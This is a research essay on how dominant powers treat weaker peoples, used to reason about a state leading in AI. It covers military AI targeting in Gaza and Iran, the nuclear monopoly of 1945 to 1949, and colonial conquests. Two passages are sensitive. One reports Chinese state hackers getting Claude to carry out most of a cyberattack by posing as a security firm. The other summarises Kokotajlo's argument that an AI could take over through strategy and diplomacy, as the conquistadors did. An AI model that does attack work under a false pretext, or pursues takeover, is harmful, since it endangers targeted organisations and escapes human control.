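Israel's treatment of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank may be the closest current parallel to how a leading AI power would treat foreign populations. Israel isn't one of the two leading AI powers, but it has overwhelming power over these Palestinians, who can't vote in its elections.

Israel's military used to have trouble finding enough targets. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said in 2023 that it once identified about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system then produced 100 in a day.

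After Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel began a large bombing campaign in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system called Lavender. The officers said it scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant.

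The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that commanders had let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike, which supports part of the officers' account.

Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025. Nobody outside the Israeli military can say how many came from strikes that AI had suggested. Even by the officers' account, people decided how many bystander deaths to accept. AI may have contributed mainly by supplying more targets than human analysts could have found, which let commanders apply those permissive rules thousands of times.

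Israel also used commercial technology to monitor Palestinians. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of millions of phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's servers. Intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the unit choose bombing targets and find grounds for arrests. Microsoft said it hadn't known what the unit was storing. In September it cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services, on the principle that it doesn't help anyone carry out mass surveillance of civilians. Unlike Anthropic's limit, that principle covers foreigners. But by then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

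### AI in American operations

In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI had helped find targets by identifying objects in images, and that people had checked its suggestions. Iraq's government said the strikes killed 16 people in Iraq, including civilians, though nobody has shown that AI caused any of those deaths.

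The Wall Street Journal reported that the American military also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that seized Nicolás Maduro. Cuba said 32 of its officers died defending him. Claude's role is still unclear and may have been limited to summarising documents.

AI had a larger role in the war on Iran. According to The Washington Post, Maven, running on Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump urged Iranians to take over their government.

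A missile also hit a girls' school in Minab that day. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American newspapers reported that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed the United States and traced the mistake to outdated information about the site. There is no public proof that AI selected the school. But when an AI ranks hundreds of targets quickly, people have less time to notice that a source is out of date, unless commanders deliberately slow down.

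### Chinese espionage and intimidation

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. The hackers had told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing its clients' defences. By Anthropic's account, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, such as finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data, while people made a few important decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, partly because Claude sometimes invented passwords. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence to check its account, and China denied involvement.

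In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked the chatbot to edit reports on a campaign against the government's critics, including some living abroad. The reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. In one case, operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States. The user also asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but ChatGPT refused. OpenAI could confirm some of the online activity, though not everything in the reports. Most of the Chinese influence campaigns OpenAI had described earlier reached few real people.

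These accounts come from American companies, which have good reason to expose Chinese users and much less reason to expose their own government. Amodei lists "cyber operations" among the Pentagon's uses of Claude, but Anthropic has published no comparable account of whom those operations affected. China has not fought a war recently, so nobody knows how carefully its army would choose targets with AI.

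### Which outcomes the cases resemble

| Case | Closest outcome | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| American strikes in Iraq and Syria, 2024 | Containment | The targets were militias, not a rival state |
| American bombing of Iran, 2026 | Containment and attempted regime change | Few details of AI's role are public |
| Israeli bombing of Gaza | Mass harm | AI's share of the deaths is unknown |
| Israeli recording of Palestinians' calls | Domination | Israel says its surveillance prevents attacks |
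| Chinese hacking | None by itself | The harm depends on how China uses the data |
| Chinese intimidation of critics abroad | Domination, on a small scale | Many of the targets are Chinese emigrants |

The American use of AI in Venezuela is as hard to classify as the operation it supported. Ordinary spying is not one of the five outcomes, but it can contribute to any of them. The United States might use an intercepted message to find a missile or blackmail a minister, and AI would make both easier.

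These cases are better evidence of how governments use an additional tool than of what they would do with power that nobody could resist. Israel and the United States could have bombed the same places without AI, as both had done before. A state with a decisive lead would not necessarily kill on the scale seen in Gaza, where Israel was fighting an enemy hidden among civilians and much better AI might have let it find and disarm that enemy with far fewer deaths. The milder cases are no reason for comfort either, because China's hackers still had to fear exposure and the United States still had to fear Iranian missiles and a higher oil price.

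The legal distinction between citizens and foreigners is a better guide to the future, because it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. A superintelligence could read a Kenyan's email under the same US rules that apply to a human analyst today. Congress would have to change those rules on behalf of foreigners, who can't vote in US elections.

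## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between about 110,000 and 210,000 people, most of them civilians. For the next four years no other country had the bomb. American officials came to see the Soviet Union as a dangerous enemy and expected it to build a bomb eventually, but they never used their monopoly to disarm or rule it. People who expect a leading state to show restraint cite this case more often than any other, because no government has come closer to having a weapon that nobody could counter.

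### What the bombs could have done

The monopoly was weaker than it looked from outside. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, the United States had the following numbers of bombs:

| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Delivering atomic bombs would have been hard. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter by the political scientist Paul Avey, says that from 1946 until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 American bombers could carry one. They were based in New Mexico, so they would have needed foreign airfields to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 people took nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack. Half of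 the 303 simulated drops missed by more than 10,100 feet, which was too far for a bomb like Hiroshima's to destroy the target.

The Soviet army could meanwhile have punished America's friends. It had about 175 divisions, while the main American combat forces in Germany were two divisions. A policy paper that President Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

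American planners therefore expected to lose most of Europe first and then bomb the Soviet Union while the United States mobilised. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces this strategy through successive war plans. Pincher, drafted in 1946, called for atomic attacks on Soviet industry from bases in Britain, Egypt and India, followed by an invasion if necessary. In Broiler, from 1947, planners acknowledged that bombing urban factories would kill many civilians and counted their suffering as an added benefit. Crankshaft's planners considered attacking the Soviet people directly in 1948, but held back because they wanted to understand better whether killing civilians would break a country's will.

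By 1949 the American plan was to hit 70 Soviet cities, home to 28 million people, with atomic bombs in about 30 days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by a committee of six officers (Harmon, Rice and colleagues), estimated that if every bomb reached its target, as many as 2.7 million people would die and Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 percent. But the committee didn't expect the Soviet government to surrender. It thought the bombing would make most of the population more willing to fight, and that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. This judgement was probably right, since the Soviet Union had just won the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people.

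The monopoly was therefore not a decisive strategic advantage, though it frightened Stalin. In public he played down the bomb, but he told his scientists that building one would "remove the great danger from us". In 1945 he dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan after Truman refused it, and in 1946 he withdrew his troops from Iran. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 but left the air routes open, and he lifted the blockade the following May after American and British aircraft had kept the city supplied. Avey attributes some of this caution to the bomb but admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered it in their decisions about Berlin. If he is right, the monopoly helped the United States contain its rival without an attack or even an explicit threat.

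### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly. A report overseen by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal concluded in March that ordinary inspections couldn't stop countries from secretly making bombs. It proposed that an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, control all the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. Once the controls were working, the United States would surrender its own bombs.

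Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, in a speech that the Carnegie Endowment quotes, Baruch told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He had added to the plan a demand that no country be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the rules.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about who would go first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet government wanted a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing ones before any controls began. Each plan required one side to trust a promise that the other might later break, which is the commitment problem. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the UN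 commission responsible for them closed in 1952, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on LessWrong.

The Baruch Plan is some evidence of American restraint, since a government bent on ruling the world would be unlikely to offer its best weapon to an international agency. But the offer was also safe, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the end of the process, and its scientists would still have known how to make more if the agreement collapsed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the plan, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

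American enthusiasm for arms control faded. In April 1950 *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of policy towards the Soviet Union, considered what to do if Moscow accepted effective control of atomic and conventional weapons but changed nothing else. It advised the government to think very carefully before agreeing, partly because giving up atomic weapons would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which had the larger army.

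### Calls for an ultimatum or an attack

The United States could have tried to impose the Baruch Plan instead of proposing it. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland scholar's study for the Pentagon, asks why Truman did not threaten to destroy one Soviet city after another until Stalin let an international body take over his nuclear industry. Japan had surrendered under a similar threat. (Japan had also lost its navy and most of its large cities by then, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it.)

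The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its monopoly to stop any other country from getting the bomb, but he expected Americans to be too humane to try. After 1949 he urged concessions to the Soviet Union and played down what he had said. According to the study, this change may have been consistent rather than hypocritical, because Stalin could by then retaliate. Winston Churchill, then out of office, also favoured forcing a confrontation while the monopoly lasted.

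John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had helped design the bomb, thought that a Soviet arsenal would make war inevitable and that the United States should therefore attack first. Life magazine later quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" His argument is logical if war was inevitable. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, which suggests that it was not, although the world may have been lucky.

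Some senior officers in the armed forces took the idea of striking first seriously. A board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reported in 1947 that attacking first would be the only generally effective defence against atomic weapons. It wanted Congress to redefine aggression so that a president could strike an enemy who was preparing to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these paragraphs for Truman's attention and agreed that he should consider the change. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught his students that destroying an enemy's air power before it could attack was a form of defence.

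Truman was willing to use the bomb again, but not to start a war with it. In September 1948 he approved a policy, NSC 30, that required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons if war came. He told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision, but would make it if necessary. He opposed preventive war, writing in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", as Gentile reports.

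The most public American calls for an attack came after the Soviet test had ended the monopoly. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson then said that, if ordered, he could destroy the five sites of the Soviet bomb programme in a week, and the air force removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* (1950) explained that his boast was unconvincing because, even if American bombers destroyed the factories, the Soviet Union probably had between 10 and 60 finished bombs, and nobody knew where they were.

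*NSC 68* had already rejected preventive war that April. It argued that atomic bombing wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender, and that a long war would follow in which the Soviet army might occupy most of Europe and Asia. It also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". The paper added that the United States was not prepared even to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force Moscow into agreements. But if a Soviet attack was already on its way, it said, the United States should try to strike first.

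### Why the United States held back

A shortage of bombs is the simplest explanation for Truman's restraint. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, too few to conquer the Soviet Union, and the officers who studied the much larger attack planned for 1949 didn't think it would win a war either. The Office of Net Assessment study objects that the government could have built more bombs sooner and kept a larger army in Europe. A state determined to dominate the world would have made both a priority, so the small arsenal is some evidence of modest American aims. But if the shortage held Truman back, this case gives no reason to expect restraint from a state with a decisive lead.

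The same study argues that moral refusal was the most important reason. It says Americans saw themselves as people who fought only when attacked, and that Pearl Harbor had strengthened this belief. The refusal was real, but it applied only to starting a war. The government had burned Tokyo, destroyed Hiroshima and drawn up plans to bomb 70 Soviet cities, so it did not object to killing foreign civilians in large numbers once at war.

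A rule against starting wars could still restrain a state with a decisive lead, because the rule doesn't depend on the chance of losing. But it might not cover everything such a lead made possible. If AI could disable a rival's missiles in an afternoon without killing anyone, many officials would not consider that starting a war. The rule has also failed when American leaders expected an easy victory, as in Iraq in 2003.

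Another explanation is that the American public was tired of war. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later, and in January 1946 thousands of soldiers in Manila marched to demand that the army send them home. This mood would have made an occupation of the Soviet Union nearly impossible. The United States was occupying Germany and Japan, but both had surrendered. War-weariness explains less well why Truman issued no ultimatum, since a threat of bombing would have needed few extra troops. Of the explanations, this one is the least reassuring about AI, because a government with robot soldiers would not face troops demanding to go home.

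American leaders may also have thought that they had plenty of time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* says that the Soviet test came far sooner than Washington had thought possible. However, General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, warned in January 1947 that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years. Leaders who expect a monopoly to last ten years have less reason to start a terrible war in the third. A state that expected to keep its lead in AI could likewise wait, but one that expected to lose a decisive lead within months would be under far more pressure to use it, even if it had no wish to rule anyone.

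The years after 1949 help separate these explanations. The belief in a lasting monopoly was gone, and the American arsenal grew to 299 bombs in 1950 and 438 in 1951, many times what the Soviet Union had. The United States still didn't attack. Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a shortage of bombs explains less each year. The Soviet army and the moral objection to starting a war both remained. Nobody can tell from this record whether the moral objection would have prevented an attack by itself, because the United States never had the chance to disarm the Soviet Union without risking Western Europe.

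### Wars against countries without the bomb

The American monopoly is only one case, but other countries without nuclear weapons have since faced nuclear-armed opponents. Avey reports in *Tempting Fate* that one widely used list of wars from 1945 to 2010 contains sixteen between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, and nineteen in which neither side had nuclear weapons. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Vietnam fought China in 1979. Non-nuclear states often started the dispute, and in other cases they could have avoided war by making concessions that left their territory and hold on power intact.

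Avey concludes that wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state happen about as often as wars between two non-nuclear states, but there are far fewer pairs of the first kind. In 2010 the United Nations had 192 members, nine of them with nuclear weapons, which makes 1,647 pairs in which only one side was nuclear and 16,653 in which neither was. Per pair, wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state were therefore roughly eight times as common. This doesn't mean that nuclear weapons cause wars, because nuclear states tend to be powerful countries with interests far from home, while most other pairs of countries have neither a reason nor the means to fight each other. But the higher rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that states with overwhelming weapons mostly leave weaker ones alone.

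Avey argues that a country without nuclear weapons may risk fighting one that has them because using the weapons has drawbacks even for a state that can't suffer nuclear retaliation. A nuclear strike may destroy whatever the state is fighting over, harm nearby friends, turn neutral countries against it, bring in new enemies, or persuade other countries to build bombs of their own. The weaker side counts on these drawbacks and tries to keep them greater than the benefits of a strike. Egypt, for instance, fought in 1973 to regain the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured six years earlier, and a war there threatened Israel less than a march on Tel Aviv would have.

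Avey therefore predicts, surprisingly, that non-nuclear states with weak armies are freer to fight a nuclear state than those with strong armies. A strong army threatens the nuclear state's survival and gives it a reason to use the bomb. The Soviet Union had a strong army, so it had to be very careful over Berlin. Avey therefore also expects most of these wars to be between very unequal opponents and not to seriously threaten the nuclear state's territory or government.

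His cases can show only so much, because he leaves out countries so weak that they had no way to act on their grievances, and those are the countries most like Kenya facing a superintelligent power. He also cites research by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, who found that nuclear states usually get their way in crises with non-nuclear ones, and quickly. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann are more sceptical that a state able to destroy a country can also make it obey. The wars show that some weak states resist, but they are poor evidence about how many others gave in without a fight.

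No nuclear state used its nuclear weapons in any of the sixteen wars, including wars that went badly for the nuclear side, such as Vietnam. That is a more impressive record of restraint than the four years of American monopoly. But the restraint applied only to nuclear weapons, and a state can inflict mass harm on a population without using its most powerful weapon. American bombers destroyed most of North Korea's cities with ordinary explosives and napalm, and the wars in Korea and Vietnam each killed more than a million civilians by many estimates.

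### From the bomb to superintelligence

The American monopoly shows that a large technological lead over a hated rival does not by itself make a government attack, even when some of its cleverest advisers say logic requires it. But attacking had an enormous downside for Truman, so his restraint doesn't establish what a government would do without one.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman finds the early nuclear age a partly useful guide to superintelligence, since strategists still need the ideas about deterrence they developed in response to the bomb. But he thinks it would be much harder to tell when a rival had superintelligence than when it had a nuclear weapon. In 1949 American and British aircraft with special filters collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test, and even then some senior officials refused to believe that the monopoly was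 over. An AI system that crossed an equivalent threshold would leave no such debris. A leading state might therefore not realise how strong it was, which could make it cautious.

Rehman also contrasts the bomb's immediate effect with technologies such as electricity, which took decades to spread through economies and armies. That contrast is smaller than it seems, because the United States needed four years to get from two bombs to 170. Superintelligence might become useful faster than the bomb did, because a government that had trained a powerful AI could run as many copies as its chips allowed, whereas building a bomb required scarce material and a team of specialists. But factories would still have to build any weapons the copies designed.

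A state leading in AI today would also face rivals that already have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked until 1949. Like Fearon, Rehman doubts that AI would make those weapons useless. He expects AI to help countries hide their own submarines as well as hunt for others', so any decisive advantage could be brief and hard to recognise. If he is right, an American lead in AI would threaten China and Russia less than the American nuclear monopoly threatened the Soviet Union.

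The most important difference between the atomic bomb and advanced AI is in what they can do. An atomic bomb can destroy a city, but it can't govern one, find a hidden factory or kill a general without killing his neighbours. These limits account for many of the drawbacks that Avey thinks have discouraged nuclear states from using their weapons, and for much of the practical case against war in *NSC 68*. If Truman had had an AI that could ground the Soviet air force, cut Stalin off from his army and keep order in Moscow afterwards, he could have attacked without endangering Western Europe or killing many people, and only the moral objection to attacking would have remained.

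## What dominant powers did to weaker peoples

The Soviet Union could have answered an atomic attack in 1948 by overrunning Western Europe. Most peoples who faced a much stronger state had no comparable way to hit back. Some nearly died out, while others received food aid and a new constitution.

The cases vary so widely that anyone can pick ones that suit a conclusion, such as the Congo for a pessimist or Japan after 1945 for an optimist. Scholars face the same problem. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) examines how the winners of great wars used their power, but Roland (2003) notes in a review that it concentrates on "non-predator states", so it can't show how often a winner becomes a predator. Cases where a state left its neighbours alone are also easy to overlook, because historians have little to write about them.

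Counting cruel and kind empires therefore proves little. Comparisons are more useful between two cases that are alike in most respects, or within one state whose behaviour changed as its circumstances did. For each case it helps to ask how large the gap in power was, whether the weaker people could turn to a rival power, what the stronger state wanted, what happened to the population, and what limited the harm.

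### Spain in Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 he had destroyed the Aztec empire, which ruled several million people. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, cited these conquests in a 2020 blog post as precedents for a takeover by AI. His third example was the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who also had cannons.

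Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquest of Mexico to argue that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over the world. Steel, horses and guns gave the conquistadors an advantage, but Aztec warriors still killed Spaniards. He doubts that 500 local men with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico, and he credits the rest of the Spaniards' success to their skill and experience in strategy and diplomacy. He is writing about an AI that acts for itself, but a government with AI advisers might have the same advantages.

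Diplomacy mattered. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Many of the allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, hated Aztec rule. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies who help win the next.

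The political scientist J. C. Sharman thinks technology explains even less. He argues in *Myths of military revolution* that European expeditions overseas lacked the innovations that transformed warfare in Europe. He thinks Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by winning local allies and deferring to powerful states they couldn't beat. The New York Journal of Books review of his book *Empires of the Weak* adds European diseases to his explanation of the American conquests.

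Alliances alone don't explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling allies who outnumbered them by about a hundred to one. Kokotajlo argues that the Spaniards had done this before, in the Canary Islands, whereas nobody in Mexico had met people like them. Disease is at least as good an explanation, because the epidemics that weakened the Aztecs went on to kill most of the allies too. Kokotajlo replies that Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease, but Albuquerque wanted ports, which are much easier to hold than empires.

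Sharman's objection applies less to later conquests. According to StrategyPage, he accepts in his book that industrial technology and modern medicine gave Europeans control of most of the world in the nineteenth century. A state with superintelligent AI would probably have at least that kind of advantage. The earlier conquests are more informative about a state with a smaller lead, which might still take over a country whose people hated their rulers enough to help the invader.

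Those who help the victor would be relying on its goodwill, as in the Vassal's Wager. The Spaniards broke the treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. The Tlaxcalans kept some privileges that other peoples lost but still became subjects of the Spanish king.

The Spanish crown did not plan the conquest of Mexico. Cortés went without permission, and when the governor of Cuba sent soldiers to arrest him, he defeated them and recruited the survivors. A government's intentions are therefore not enough to predict how foreigners will be treated, because ambitious people may act first and then present the government with a profitable result.

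### Disease, violence and forced labour

Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, reports that Peru's population fell from about 9 million to 600,000 by 1620. Central Mexico's fell to about 1 million from what historians estimate was between 10 and 25 million. Both regions lost at least 90 percent of their people.

Smallpox, measles and other diseases new to the Americas probably killed far more people than Spanish weapons did. If disease explained everything, though, the losses should have been similar wherever the diseases went. Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, finds that they weren't:

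- The Taínos of the Caribbean were close to extinction before smallpox reached them in 1518. The Spaniards had forced them to mine gold and had taken them away from their farms and families.
- The Guaraní of Paraguay had repeated epidemics and still flourished. Many of them lived in Jesuit missions, which gave them some protection from slave raiders and colonists.
- In Peru, civil wars caused most of the decline during the first two decades of Spanish rule.

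These comparisons are imperfect because other diseases may have reached the Taínos before smallpox did. Climate also mattered. Spain ruled both the highlands of the central Andes and the nearby coast, but Newson cites estimates that by 1571 the highlands had one survivor for every 3.4 original inhabitants, while the coast had one for every 58.

Nobody can divide the deaths neatly among disease, violence and forced labour, because each made the others worse. Suppose an epidemic kills 30 percent of a population every 25 years. If the survivors' numbers grow by 1 percent a year between epidemics, about 65 percent of the original population is left after a century. If the same epidemics strike but the survivors' numbers shrink by 1 percent a year between them, because people are hungry, overworked or living apart from their spouses, only about 9 percent is left.

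The shortage of workers then encouraged more coercion. W. W. Norton's *The Americas Join the Global Web* explains that the population collapse made labour more valuable, and cites estimates that colonists enslaved 2 to 4 million native people from 1500 to 1800. Spain also adapted the *mita*, the Incas' system of compulsory labour, to supply its mines with workers.

The Spanish crown had selfish as well as religious reasons to stop the decline of the native population, since it collected less tribute as people died. In 1542 it banned the enslavement of native people and limited colonists' rights to their labour. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the king's viceroy, and the crown withdrew some of the limits.

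### Rubber, land and opium

King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. Other governments had recognised his claim partly because he promised to fight the slave trade. When rubber became valuable in the 1890s, his officials set quotas for Congolese villages and held women hostage until the men delivered. Soldiers killed people in villages that fell short. To prove that they hadn't wasted their cartridges, they cut off hands, sometimes from living people. Most of these soldiers were Africans serving under European officers.

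Nobody took a census in the Congo until the 1920s, so estimates of the population loss range from about 1 million to more than 10 million. Hunger, sleeping sickness and a falling birth rate probably account for more of the loss than shooting. But men who spent weeks gathering rubber couldn't grow food, and families who fled from the soldiers had little shelter or medicine. Missionaries' photographs and a campaign led by the British journalist E. D. Morel eventually embarrassed Belgium's parliament into taking the colony away from Leopold.

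Leopold terrorised the Congolese because he needed their labour. The idea that foreigners are safer when a powerful state wants their labour depends on their being able to refuse to work or go elsewhere. People who can't do either may be in more danger when a state needs them than when it ignores them.

A people who are of no use to the stronger side can fare even worse if that side wants their land. In what is now Namibia, German settlers wanted the Herero people's land and cattle. The Herero revolted in 1904, and General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert and ordered his soldiers to shoot any who came back. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had argued against destroying them because the colony needed their labour. Berlin cancelled the order after about two months, but thousands of survivors then died in forced-labour camps. Perhaps 80,000 Herero had lived in the colony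 before the war, and a 1911 count found about 15,000.

The first Opium War of 1839–1842 was much less deadly, although British steamships and guns outclassed China's. British merchants had been smuggling Indian opium into China, and Chinese officials had destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it. Britain went to war for compensation and better terms of trade. The fighting killed thousands of Chinese and fewer than 100 British troops. China had to pay 21 million silver dollars, open five ports and give up Hong Kong.

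Britain didn't try to govern China's 400 million people, which would have been ruinously expensive and added little to its profits. This fits the argument that a state will prefer trade to conquest. But Britain imposed the trade by force, and foreigners kept special privileges in China until 1943. Parliament didn't stop the use of force, although a motion criticising the government's handling of China failed by only nine votes in April 1840.

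### Britain against the slave trade

While the British navy was fighting for opium merchants in China, it was also freeing slaves off West Africa. British ships had carried about half of all the people sold across the Atlantic in the years before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries end it too.

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive moral effort on behalf of foreigners in modern history. They count a policy as costly moral action only if its supporters justify it on moral grounds and it leaves the country's own citizens worse off. About 5,000 British people died in the effort, mostly of disease. They estimate the economic losses as follows:

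| Source of the loss | Share of national income per year, 1808–1867 |
|---|---|
| Slave trade and supplies for it | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work | 0.05% |

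Kaufmann and Pape give the total as 1.78 percent, although these figures add up to 1.95 percent. Either way, most of Britain's loss came from giving up profits from slavery. Its work against other countries' slave traders took only 0.05 percent of national income, less than a quarter of the share that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. The case should still encourage people who fear domination, because it is evidence that a dominant state can stop exploiting foreigners, but it is weaker evidence that such a state will spend heavily to help them.

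The navy's patrols were also less effective than their fame suggests. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), summarising research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, reports that the patrols used more than 14 percent of the fleet at their peak and freed about 150,000 people over the whole campaign. But by Kaufmann and Pape's figures, traders shipped about 2.1 million slaves across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. The trade fell most after Brazil passed its own law against it in 1850. British force contributed, since warships had been seizing Brazilian slave ships, but *Myths and Lessons of Liberal Intervention* objects to accounts that credit Britain alone and leave out what Brazilians did.

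Britain's motives seem to have been sincere. Gwee and Tan studied votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols and found that members supported them mainly for ideological reasons. According to Kaufmann and Pape, British abolitionists cared less about humanity in general than about ridding their own society of sin and corruption. Close party politics also helped the abolitionists, because factions that needed their votes had to support their cause. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that voters almost never care enough about foreigners alone to accept such losses. If they are right, foreigners would be safest from a leading state whose citizens saw harming them as a disgrace to their own country.

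Even Britain's campaign against the slave trade led to conquest. In 1851 the navy bombarded Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, and replaced its king with a rival who promised to end the trade. Ten years later Britain annexed the city.

### Germany, Japan and Eastern Europe after 1945

After the Second World War, the United States occupied Japan and part of Germany, while the Soviet Union occupied most of Eastern Europe. Both occupiers had overwhelming military power over the people they controlled.

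The American occupation of Germany began harshly. Its first directive told commanders not to rebuild the German economy, and by the spring of 1946 the official ration in the American zone had fallen to about 1,300 calories a day. In July 1947, as relations with Moscow worsened, Washington issued a new directive calling for a stable and productive Germany. American aid followed, and West Germans elected their own government in 1949. In Japan, American officials drafted a democratic constitution and made landlords sell their fields to tenants. The occupation ended in 1952, though Okinawa remained under American rule until 1972.

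After the Second World War, the Soviet Union installed communist governments in Eastern Europe and took factories, railway track and coal. The economist Paul Marer estimated that it extracted about $14 billion from the region in the decade after the war, roughly what the United States gave Western Europe through the Marshall Plan. When Hungarians revolted in 1956, Soviet troops crushed the uprising. About 2,500 Hungarians died and 200,000 fled the country.

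The war explains some of the difference. The United States had grown richer, while the Soviet Union was in ruins and wanted machinery, as well as a buffer against another invasion from the west. Revenge can't explain the Soviet treatment of Poland and Czechoslovakia, which had been Germany's victims. The two occupiers' political systems probably also mattered a great deal. American officials could imagine a freely elected Japanese government as an ally, but Stalin had good reason to expect that free elections in Poland would produce a hostile one.

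Ikenberry explains American restraint more generally. He argues that a state that wins a major war can dominate other states, abandon them, or build an order they will accept. For them to accept it, the winner must convince them that it won't dominate or abandon them, so it joins institutions that restrict its own power as well as theirs. The United States did this after 1945 through the United Nations, NATO and other organisations. It gave up some freedom of action in return for an order that would keep serving its interests, while weaker countries gave up some independence in return for protection against American domination or neglect.

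Ikenberry expects a larger gap in power to make this bargain more likely, because the leader can give up more and weaker states have more to fear without a deal. He also thinks democracies are better able to make such commitments believable. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises *After Victory* but is sceptical of its claims about binding institutions. Such institutions did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry tests his theory against that war and the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order.

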